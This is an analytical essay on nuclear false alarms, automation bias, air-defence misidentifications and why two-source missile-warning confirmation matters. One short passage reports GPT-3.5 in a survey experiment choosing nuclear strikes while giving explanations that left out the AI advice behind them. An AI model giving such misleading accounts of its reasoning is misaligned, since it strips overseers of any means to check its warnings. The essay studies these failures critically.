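Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The missiles would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have wanted most of that time to decide how to respond.

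The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction to headquarters. By his own account he was far from sure. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had recently entered service. Operators watching the satellite images could not see a missile. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he knew he was right only when nothing had happened after 23 minutes. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds resembled rocket exhaust.

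Petrov's interviews only partly support the popular story that he disobeyed orders and prevented a nuclear war. He said that the rules told him to rely on the computer's readings, which he did not do. But they set no limit on how long he could think, and he did report the event, as a fault. He could not launch anything himself. By some accounts the computer also passed its alarm to higher command automatically, so he could not have hidden it by staying silent.

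Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single warning system. The rule is plausible, although a government would be expected to say this, and Petrov's report was only one input. But Soviet leaders were unusually fearful in autumn 1983, and nobody knows how they would have responded if a duty officer had told them the attack was real. Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, which is particularly true of this case because the main witness is Petrov himself, speaking years later.

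### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from the coast of Norway. It looked on Russian radar like the start of an American nuclear attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response, according to Kimball's article reprinted in Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

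The timing of this case is poorly documented. Commonplace Facts (2015), a blog, reports that Russian leaders had ten minutes to decide and that operators used eight of them before concluding that the rocket's path did not threaten Russia. On their screens, the rocket had looked like a Trident missile launched from a submarine, on a course suited to a high-altitude explosion that would blind the radars before a larger attack. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied Russia's warning system, thought its satellites also helped, because they showed that nothing had been launched from the American missile fields.

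This is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state. It is unclear how close it came to a launch. Activating the command system puts a leader in touch with his commanders and lets him order a launch, but Yeltsin would still have had to give the order. Much of the story also depends on his own statement, and he had some reason to advertise his control of a great power's arsenal because his army was then struggling in Chechnya.

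### Lin's training tape

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin argues that machine learning would have made the 1979 false alarm more dangerous. He imagines a system that combines all early-warning data to determine whether an attack is under way. It would "almost certainly" have interpreted the training tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that an attack would. Only someone who could look outside those data would realise that the warning was false, and the system's conclusion would give leaders unjustified confidence.

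In the sequential test, faster processing or more readings would not help against a test tape that perfectly imitates an attack. Each reading is exactly as probable if the tape is running as it is in a real attack, so the running total never moves. The two explanations can then be separated only by how often each event occurs. Test data entered the live system at least three times between November 1979 and March 1980, and no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. A model that included leaked test data among its possible explanations would therefore have strongly favoured a leak, while one limited to missiles and natural clutter would have selected missiles. The designers would have to think of leaked test data beforehand to include it.

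However, according to Brown, NORAD's display showed the simulated attack during the 1979 alarm while the satellites and radars were reporting nothing. Software that took its data straight from the sensors would have had the same contradictory evidence as the officers and could have found the contradiction at least as fast, so Lin's prediction is probably wrong for that design. It is right for software that relied on NORAD's processed data, which would have received only the simulation.

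His argument fits a less famous event better. On 6 March 1980 an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a test, and a satellite ground station transmitted test data as real. This time the false data came through a sensor's own channel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the quick recovery to preparation. The testers had notified every participant 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a voice line open. Everyone concerned recognised the problem immediately, and no forces reacted. A machine without access to the test schedule would have lacked the most useful evidence.

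### Where better classification would have helped

A perfect classifier would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the 1980 chip failure, because NORAD's analysis had correctly found no missiles. The communications equipment then wrote the wrong numbers into the outgoing messages. NORAD fixed the problem with conventional engineering. It added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, gave its own staff a display of what they were sending, and replaced the line-check message with one that had no space for missile numbers. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

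The 1983 alarm is the strongest case for machine learning. Unlike a rocket's exhaust, sunlight reflected off a cloud changes with the angles between the Sun, the cloud and the satellite. A model trained on enough examples of both could probably have rejected the signal before Petrov had to judge it. But the system was new, and few examples may have existed. A model trained without examples of this alignment could have made the same mistake as the original computer.

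The 1960 false alarm came from Moon echoes picked up by a radar that had just entered service, so there was no archive of earlier Moon echoes. Once engineers knew the cause, they did not need a learned model to recognise the echoes, because the Moon's position is predictable years ahead and its distance from the radar changes far more slowly than a missile's.

The rocket in 1995 was real, so a program that recognised rockets would have confirmed the launch. Better estimates of its path might have saved several of the eight minutes. The Pentagon now wants its planned threat-synthesis engine to search written reports as well as radar data. Such software might have helped more in 1995 by matching the rocket's track to Norway's notice, but only if someone had entered the notice in the system. The failure that year was that the notice never reached the people who needed it.

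Better classification might have shortened or prevented the alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995, if the developers had had the right examples or information. For the two alarms that came from NORAD's computers, separate lines to the sensors were more valuable. A modern system that replaced those lines with a single fused display could make a fault like the one in 1979 harder to notice. It would also attach a confidence score to its answer, but the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 had scores of 99.9% and "highest".

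### Knowledge from outside the sensors

| Alarm | Time available | Time to expose the error | Highest level reached | Sensor evidence | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | At least 15 min, as planned | Disputed, perhaps 20 min | NORAD's deputy commander | None clearly recorded | Khrushchev was in New York |
| 1979 | 3–7 min for the president | First doubts within 1 min, judgement within 6 | Threat assessment conference | Satellites and radars showed no attack | None recorded |
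| 1980 | 3–7 min for the president | "Within minutes" | Probably the national security adviser | No detections; command posts saw different attacks | How a real attack should unfold |
| 1983 | About 30 min flight | About 5 min, certainty after 23 | Army headquarters, perhaps higher | No missile visible in the images | Five missiles seemed too few; the system was new |
| 1995 | About 10 min, unconfirmed | About 8 min, unconfirmed | President | Path did not threaten Russia | Norway's notice, which did not arrive |

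Sensor data showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1995 were false, and it provided most of the evidence in 1980. Outside knowledge mattered most in 1960 and 1983, when people had reason to doubt the main sensor but little other data to check it against.

Such knowledge can be quick to apply, since Slemon needed only to know where Khrushchev was, but his reasoning would not have helped if Khrushchev had been in Moscow. It can also mislead. Petrov expected a real attack to be massive, but the false attack on NORAD's display in 1979 was massive too, so an officer who applied his rule there would have become more confident that the alarm was real. The same rule could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles. In 1995 Russian officers feared that a single missile was the start of a war, contrary to Petrov's assumption.

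The test notices of March 1980 were more dependable context than guesses about what an enemy would or would not do. In a crisis, such guesses may point towards an attack. The notices were specific, came from people who knew what was going to happen, and would have been easy to check by telephone. A notice of a scientific launch has the same advantages if it reaches the warning crew.

### What five good endings can prove

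If commands mishandled a share f of serious false alarms, the chance of five good outcomes in a row would be (1 − f)⁵. With f at 45%, that chance is still about 5%, so five successes alone cannot rule out at the usual 95% confidence level that people would mishandle nearly half of such alarms.

Even that calculation treats the five alarms as a fair sample, which they are not. An alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Governments also choose which records to release, and writers prefer alarms with a memorable cause, such as a moonrise or a cheap chip. Other alarms left less time. *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, published by the National Security Archive, describes one in which Odom heard of a submarine missile off Oregon and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In another, according to a White House memo posted by the archive,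 a conference ended after five minutes when officers established that two missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

Almost nobody expected an attack when the alarms occurred, which also helped people catch the errors. That advantage may not exist in a crisis. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations with Moscow had been more strained. People had identified the alarms as false because satellites and radars detected no launches, but during a missile test those sensors would have detected real ones.

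## How people judge a machine's warning under time pressure

The officers who exposed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all doubted what a computer showed them. Researchers have since tested whether people still question a machine that has usually been right, and how much a short deadline affects their judgement.

### Volunteers in Petrov's position

In a survey experiment, 113 people did a task resembling Petrov's. They read five scenarios of a nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each scenario, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

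A control group saw only the indicators. Everyone else also saw a risk assessment, manipulated by the experimenter but presented as the output of an AI model trained on military data. After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Some of those shown AI assessments saw four sensible ones, while the rest saw three sensible ones and one that gave an absurdly high risk for a calm scenario.

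In the fifth scenario the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the participants who had seen only sensible assessments, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of the control group and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail.

The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean only 11, 3 and 4 launches, so the AI's true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of participants said they had no relevant expertise, and none faced consequences. No group received the same advice from a person, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to an adviser. Participants were also deciding whether to start a war, whereas Petrov had to judge an attack that was supposedly under way.

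Participants also had some reason to follow the AI, since it had been right four times out of four. They typically launched once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, and the AI's score of 67% was just above that. A lower score might have persuaded far fewer of them.

The results from the group that saw the AI fail suggest that training might help. However, the group saw the failure only minutes before the test, and a crew might remember it less well after a year of correct outputs. The final scenario was a false alarm, so the experiment can't show whether these people would also have dismissed a true warning.

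Two language models answered the same survey, ten times each per condition. With reliable AI advice, GPT-3.5's launches rose from zero to nine and GPT-4's from zero to four. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But in five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data as its reason and did not mention the AI's advice. If an officer asked a model like this to explain its warning, it could give a plausible answer that left out the real reason.

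### Who follows the machine

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the answers.

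Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign them to training, so their study does not show that a short course on a new warning tool would produce the most gullible operators. People with a little knowledge may have differed from the others in many ways. Members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey are also a weak guide to officers who do it for a living.

Stronger contrary evidence does not always stop people from following a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the automated aid could be wrong. When the aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted, they still followed it about 65% of the time. That is twice the rate in the nuclear survey, perhaps because people hesitate more over a nuclear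 strike than over a simulator control.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to a military setting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw pictures of targets for less than a second each, decided which were enemies, and then heard a robot's opinion. The opinions were random, but when the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer more than half the time. They could not look at the pictures again, so the experiment shows how people behave when they have no way to check a machine's advice, which is the situation bidt's researchers expect in missile defence.

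### What a short deadline changes

None of these experiments compared longer and shorter deadlines. Those that do have mostly used everyday tasks and limits of a few seconds.

Shorter time limits usually make people less accurate, and a machine's help does not necessarily prevent this. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. In the experiment where participants saw the machine's advice before the image, the shorter limit reduced performance whether or not they had an aid. This suggests that people did not simply switch to following the aid when they had less time, since following a reliable aid should have reduced the loss.

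Findings on how time pressure affects reliance on automated advice are mixed. In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller had people search aerial photographs for military vehicles. Those with less time followed the automated aid more, which improved their results when the aid was reliable. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles and found that a deadline changed which kinds of assistance worked best. People who habitually over-relied on the AI also used it differently from those who did not. The effect of a deadline therefore probably depends on the task, when the advice appears and who receives it.

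Average accuracy can also hide the effect that matters most for false alarms. In an invented example, a machine is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is right. If the person follows the machine in half of all cases, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%. Under a deadline, the person's own accuracy falls to 65% and they follow the machine in 80% of cases, but overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%.

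| Invented example | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the person follows the machine | 50% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the machine is wrong | 40% | 13% |

A command that measured only overall accuracy would see no change, although its staff now caught a third as many machine errors.

Evidence on the search for contrary information is more consistent. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier and colleagues (2007) asked 93 professional pilots to diagnose problems in cockpit scenarios by looking up whatever information they needed. Under time pressure, the pilots looked up less and made more wrong diagnoses, and the effect was worse when some of the information conflicted with the rest. Conflicting information exposed the false alarm in 1979. This result is more relevant to warning crews than most because the pilots were trained professionals,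 although they were working through scenarios and not flying.

A little more time can help people reject bad advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict students' results with an AI's help and gave them 10 to 25 seconds. With more time, the workers were more likely to depart from the AI's prediction when it was wrong. Doubling the time can't be expected to have the same effect on an officer with several minutes, a headset and a screen full of tracks.

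Researchers have asked different questions in studies with military and security professionals. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of more than a hundred national-security experts with those of language models in a wargame about a US-China crisis, but they did not vary the time for checking a warning. No public experiment appears to have given serving missile-warning officers a false machine warning under different deadlines. Such an experiment could use invented tracks, so it would not need secret data.

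### The Vincennes

Air defence crews have made real decisions under deadlines like those in the laboratory, and official inquiries have examined the worst of them. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

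The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The error began with the equipment that reads identification codes. Its operator had pointed it at the airport, and it did not follow the aircraft after take-off, so he probably picked up the code of a military plane still on the ground. After he reported an F-14, a colleague called out falling altitudes while the system's data showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty attributed the mistaken altitude reports to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts data to fit what they already expect. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Anyone who wanted to check the reports had to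 read changing numbers on a small display and work out the trend.

Some contrary evidence did reach the captain. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. Someone had also looked through the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides, who was tracking the same aircraft, judged it no threat. Unlike the first captain, he was not in a gun battle, which suggests that workload mattered as well as time pressure.

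The crew would have done better to believe the computer, so automation bias does not explain this disaster. A clear display of the altitude trend would probably have helped them more than a faster classifier. A classifier might also have helped if it had used the recorded track instead of the operator's report.

### The Patriot losses

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this category covered missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to those Iraq might use.

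The crew lacked the usual means of catching the error. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to Kuwait, so the crew had a poor picture of nearby friendly aircraft. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the threat had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

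Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots faced nine ballistic-missile attacks, so even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

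### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a counter-attack. The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021) traced the misidentification to a radar that was about 105 degrees out of alignment because the crew had moved the unit and failed to reset its reference to north. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

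The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. Under the unit's procedures he was not allowed to fire without permission, but he fired anyway and launched a second missile less than half a minute later. The head of Iran's aerospace forces said at the time that the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

The ten-second figure deserves some suspicion, because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and a short deadline makes the operator's mistake look more excusable. If the rule was to hold fire when out of contact, the operator had no decision to make in those ten seconds. Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that the Iranian report explained what had happened but not why.

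| Case | Time to decide | Machine error | Display or communications error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s | None in the recorded track | Altitude missing from the large screens; code reader did not follow the aircraft | Reported a climb as a descent; missed the flight in the timetable |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Poor picture of friendly aircraft; no identification reply | Criteria left too broad; crew accepted the label and fired |
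| PS752, 2020 | 10 s, according to an Iranian commander | None established apart from the misaligned radar | Message did not reach the command centre | Failed to align the radar; fired without permission |

The laboratory results fit the Patriot case best, but in all three cases people acted before they had found or used the evidence that would have stopped them, much as the pilots in Mosier's study searched less when time was short. The three cases are biased toward mistakes, whereas the nuclear false alarms are biased the other way. Commands hold inquiries when a crew shoots down an airliner but rarely when it correctly holds fire, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often people under pressure make mistakes.

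### The Gettysburg and the missing cease-fire

A more recent case shows that crews with much newer equipment can make the same mistake. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen, according to Janes. People on the ship mistook one of the carrier's own jets for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

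Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports, from the navy's investigation, that the cruiser fired at two jets between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. It destroyed one, and the missile aimed at the other passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the carrier group, who noticed that a supposed missile had a friendly marking on the display. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

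Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had needed about one minute to fire both missiles. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators also found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

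The evidence that would have corrected the error was already on somebody's screen, so faster detection would not have been enough. The information had to reach a person who could stop the firing, and that person had to act on it, as would also be true of a nuclear warning.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the full article, which the website nuclear-news (2026) reprinted, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report.

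They found that an analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The machine made the error and the analyst failed to catch it. The report's standard format probably made officers less likely to notice the error, because they were used to trusting reports that looked like this one and had no obvious sign of how the conclusion was reached. Officials told CNN that the government has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output.

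The check succeeded because someone asked where the claim came from, and it came in time because the forces had not yet boarded the ship. Ships are slow and aircraft can be recalled, so officials could still question the report after the military had started to respond. A nuclear alarm would have allowed them far less time. The article does not give the length of the check or the reason for it, so it is unclear whether a procedure prompted it or someone was simply curious.

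The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the military command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion, and China might have only protested a boarding. Several sources also said that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically. This is a workplace impression, and it does not fit easily with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that the bias depends on how much people know about AI.

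### Slovic and Lin on cognitive limits

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, whose argument about the 1979 test data appeared earlier, think such mistakes could lead to nuclear war. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that existing AI systems could do this in three ways: by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation, and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis.

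One of these blind spots is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) saw little evidence that people had changed their ways of thinking since Einstein called for this after Hiroshima. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes how people who are appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands may support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative is an attack that kills millions. A false alarm that millions are about to die would present a president with the same comparison, so an error about the facts could also change the president's moral judgement.

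*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is unjustified confidence in one's own predictions, among the biases that affect leaders. It predicts that AI and hypersonic missiles will add to the time pressure. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, considers mental shortcuts a particular problem in crises, when information is incomplete and the stakes are high. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. This claim comes from a conference abstract, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for now.

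The evidence for Slovic and Lin's three mechanisms is uneven. Experiments support the idea that people defer to a machine even when the evidence contradicts it, although none has tested a president or a warning crew. The Chinese ship is a plausible example of how an AI error could start an escalation. Information overload describes the Vincennes well, because the crew had the correct altitude but lost track of it among everything else. It describes a president's position during a missile attack less convincingly, because a president who hears only a one-minute briefing may have too little information to question the warning.

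Extra minutes would not remove psychic numbing or make a leader less overconfident. The pilots in Mosier's study and the online workers in Rastogi's did better with more time, but they were still working out what was true. A president with a list of strike options may have already accepted that the attack is real, and could spend all the extra time comparing ways to retaliate.

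## Confirmation from a second source

The best time to question an attack warning is before the president starts comparing ways to retaliate, and the usual method is to check a different kind of sensor. Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that use different physics, normally satellite infrared and ground radar. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as an American requirement, under which two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches in response.

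Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) Hays's account fits the early call in Blair's timetable. A launch would need both satellite and radar reports, though no public rule appears to require a president to wait for the radar.

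### The wait for the radar

The current infrared satellites image the whole of the Earth's surface every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, but they lose the bright plume once a missile's engines stop. A radar can follow a missile that is coasting. But its pulses travel in nearly straight lines, and the curve of the Earth hides anything below the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, the greatest distance along the ground at which a radar can see an object is

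distance = R × arccos(R / (R + altitude))

A missile 3,000 kilometres from the radar has to climb to nearly 800 kilometres before it comes into view. By Blair's figures, the radar detects the missile nine to fourteen minutes after the infrared alert, so the wait takes up more than half of the 16-minute decision window and, at worst, seven-eighths of it.

Software cannot shorten this wait, because faster processing does not make the missile rise any sooner. If a model cut the initial assessment from three minutes to nothing, the crews would have their infrared result by minute one but would still be waiting for the radar at minute ten. Staff could use the extra minutes to reach advisers or look for other evidence, but a president who insisted on confirmed data would have no more time to decide.

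The wait depends on geography. Blair told the NZ Herald that two radar sites in Alaska would detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes. Some weapons make the wait longer. During the Cold War, American generals worried about a Soviet system that would put a warhead into a partial orbit and bring it down from an unexpected direction. Radar might not have detected it until five minutes before impact, according to The Space Review, a magazine on spaceflight.

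Either type of sensor can be wrong. A paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, counts four serious false alerts. In three of them, other systems indicated an attack, but data from reliable satellites reassured leaders. In the fourth, in 1983, the false alert came from the satellites.

### Two satellites looking at one plume

Stereo coverage, which is easily confused with dual phenomenology, means that two infrared satellites detect the same plume from different angles. Software can then calculate the missile's position in three dimensions from the point where their lines of sight cross. SI 534-16, the Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, requires stereo coverage for the top rating in regional warning. Hayes explains that an area counts as "green" only if it has 100% stereo coverage.

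A second satellite viewing from a different angle exposes some errors, because sunlight reflected from a cloud towards one satellite will probably miss the other. But both satellites measure heat and send their data through the same ground stations, so a fault in the infrared processing can affect both.

| Cause of the false alarm | Two infrared satellites | Infrared and radar, processed separately |
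|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected from a cloud | Probably exposed | Exposed |
| Error in the infrared processing software | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Test data fed into both sensors' channels | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Real rocket on a harmless mission | Launch confirmed | Launch confirmed, path known later |

The instruction has a looser standard for strategic coverage. It rates infrared and radar separately, and each is green if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat could come. If each covered exactly 75%, both would be green, but their coverage might overlap in only half of the area (75 + 75 − 100 = 50%). A launch from the other half would show up on at most one type of sensor. Actual coverage may be much better, but two green ratings do not guarantee that crews can get confirmation.

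### When both sources are wrong

Two sources are worth much more than one if their errors are independent. Let m and n be the probabilities that each source mistakes a harmless event for an attack, and let r be the correlation between their mistakes. The probability that both are wrong about the same event is

joint error = m × n + r × √(m(1 − m) × n(1 − n))

If two sources each err in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, the probability that both err is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, that probability rises to 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0011, making false confirmation about 11 times as common.

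| Correlation (r) | Both wrong | Roughly one event in | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 900 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 | 200 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100% |

With 10,000 harmless events a year, two independent sources would produce one confirmed false alarm. Two sources correlated at 0.1 would produce almost 11, and each false alarm would reach the command centre with both sensors apparently in agreement.

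Such a correlation usually comes from a common-cause error, a single fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at once. In this example, a shared fault that makes both sources wrong in only one event in a thousand is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.1.

More accurate sensors are a weak remedy for correlated errors. If both error rates fell from 1% to 0.1%, independent sensors would be wrong together a hundred times less often. But if the correlation between their errors stayed at 0.1, the joint error rate would fall only to about 0.01%, which independent sensors would achieve with error rates of 1% each. It may therefore be cheaper to make two mediocre sensors independent than to improve the accuracy of two that share a fault.

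The formula applies only to harmless events. Good sensors should agree during a real attack, so a high rate of agreement across all events, including launches, is not evidence that they share errors.

Commands could test for correlation, but this takes a lot of data. In the 1% example, about 2,750 harmless events without a joint error would rule out a correlation of 0.1 with 95% confidence. If each source erred only once in 10,000 events, the test would need about 300,000 events. At the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month, that is nearly four years of data, even if radar could observe all of them. The test would also cover only ordinary clutter, so it would not detect a fault that appears during sabotage or a massive attack.

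### What machine learning does to independence

If a single fusion model processes both the infrared and the radar data, an error in the model can affect the whole result, and the officer has only one source. The display may list both sensors, but the officer cannot tell whether the radar data supported the conclusion or the model gave them almost no weight.

Richter and Tom find that Chinese military researchers favour combining measurements from many sensors, often with machine learning, to recognise missiles faster. They acknowledge that this sensor fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But they argue that combining the data makes a detection harder to trace back to its source, and that under time pressure operators may rely on a high-confidence result instead of asking whether two separate systems agree.

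Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-source rule, though they say this is difficult to judge with high confidence. They cite two signs of China's priorities. A 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese-language writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed attacks rather than false alarms. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This evidence is indirect, since technical journals naturally discuss technical solutions and a launch rule would be secret.

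Using separate models does not guarantee independent confirmation. Suppose one team trains a model on infrared data and another trains a model on radar data, but both use the same simulator because there are no real attacks to learn from. The simulator uses the same spacing between missiles in every attack, so both models learn to treat that spacing as a sign of an attack. When a neighbouring country fires a salvo of conventional missiles with similar spacing during an exercise, both models report a nuclear attack.

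Combining infrared and radar is a good check on detection, because few things other than a missile look like one to both sensors. It is a much weaker check on discrimination. When the missiles are real and both sensors have detected them correctly, two models can still misjudge them for the same reason, and the sensors' different physics does not help. There appear to be no public measurements of how strongly the errors of missile-warning models correlate, so the size of this danger is unknown.

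Sensors can also influence each other. A satellite report can tell operators where to point a radar. But if the report also causes the radar's software to lower its detection threshold, noise that it would normally reject may count as confirmation. Expectation can also lead crews to misread data, as it did on the Vincennes. A safer design would use the satellite report to point the radar and leave the threshold unchanged.

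Older software already deals with a simpler version of false confirmation. Under SI 534-16, the warning system sends the same event report over both the fast link and the slower backup. When both copies arrive, the receiving computer matches them and deletes one so that nobody processes the report twice. This kind of filter would not catch two models that have made the same mistake, because their reports look different.

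Opportunities for shared faults are probably growing. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* describes systems for warning, tracking and targeting that increasingly form a single "ecosystem". Hays asks how much weight to give data from newer military and commercial satellites, many of which have not passed the strict certification for nuclear use that the SBIRS satellites have. One possible answer is to use data from an uncertified sensor to question an alarm, but not as the second confirmation. An adversary who fed false data into that sensor could then delay a launch but not cause one.

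### Weapons that radar sees late

Hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, are no faster than a ballistic missile's warhead (Congressional Research Service, 2026), although many descriptions suggest that their speed reduces warning time. American satellites would probably detect the booster's launch as usual.

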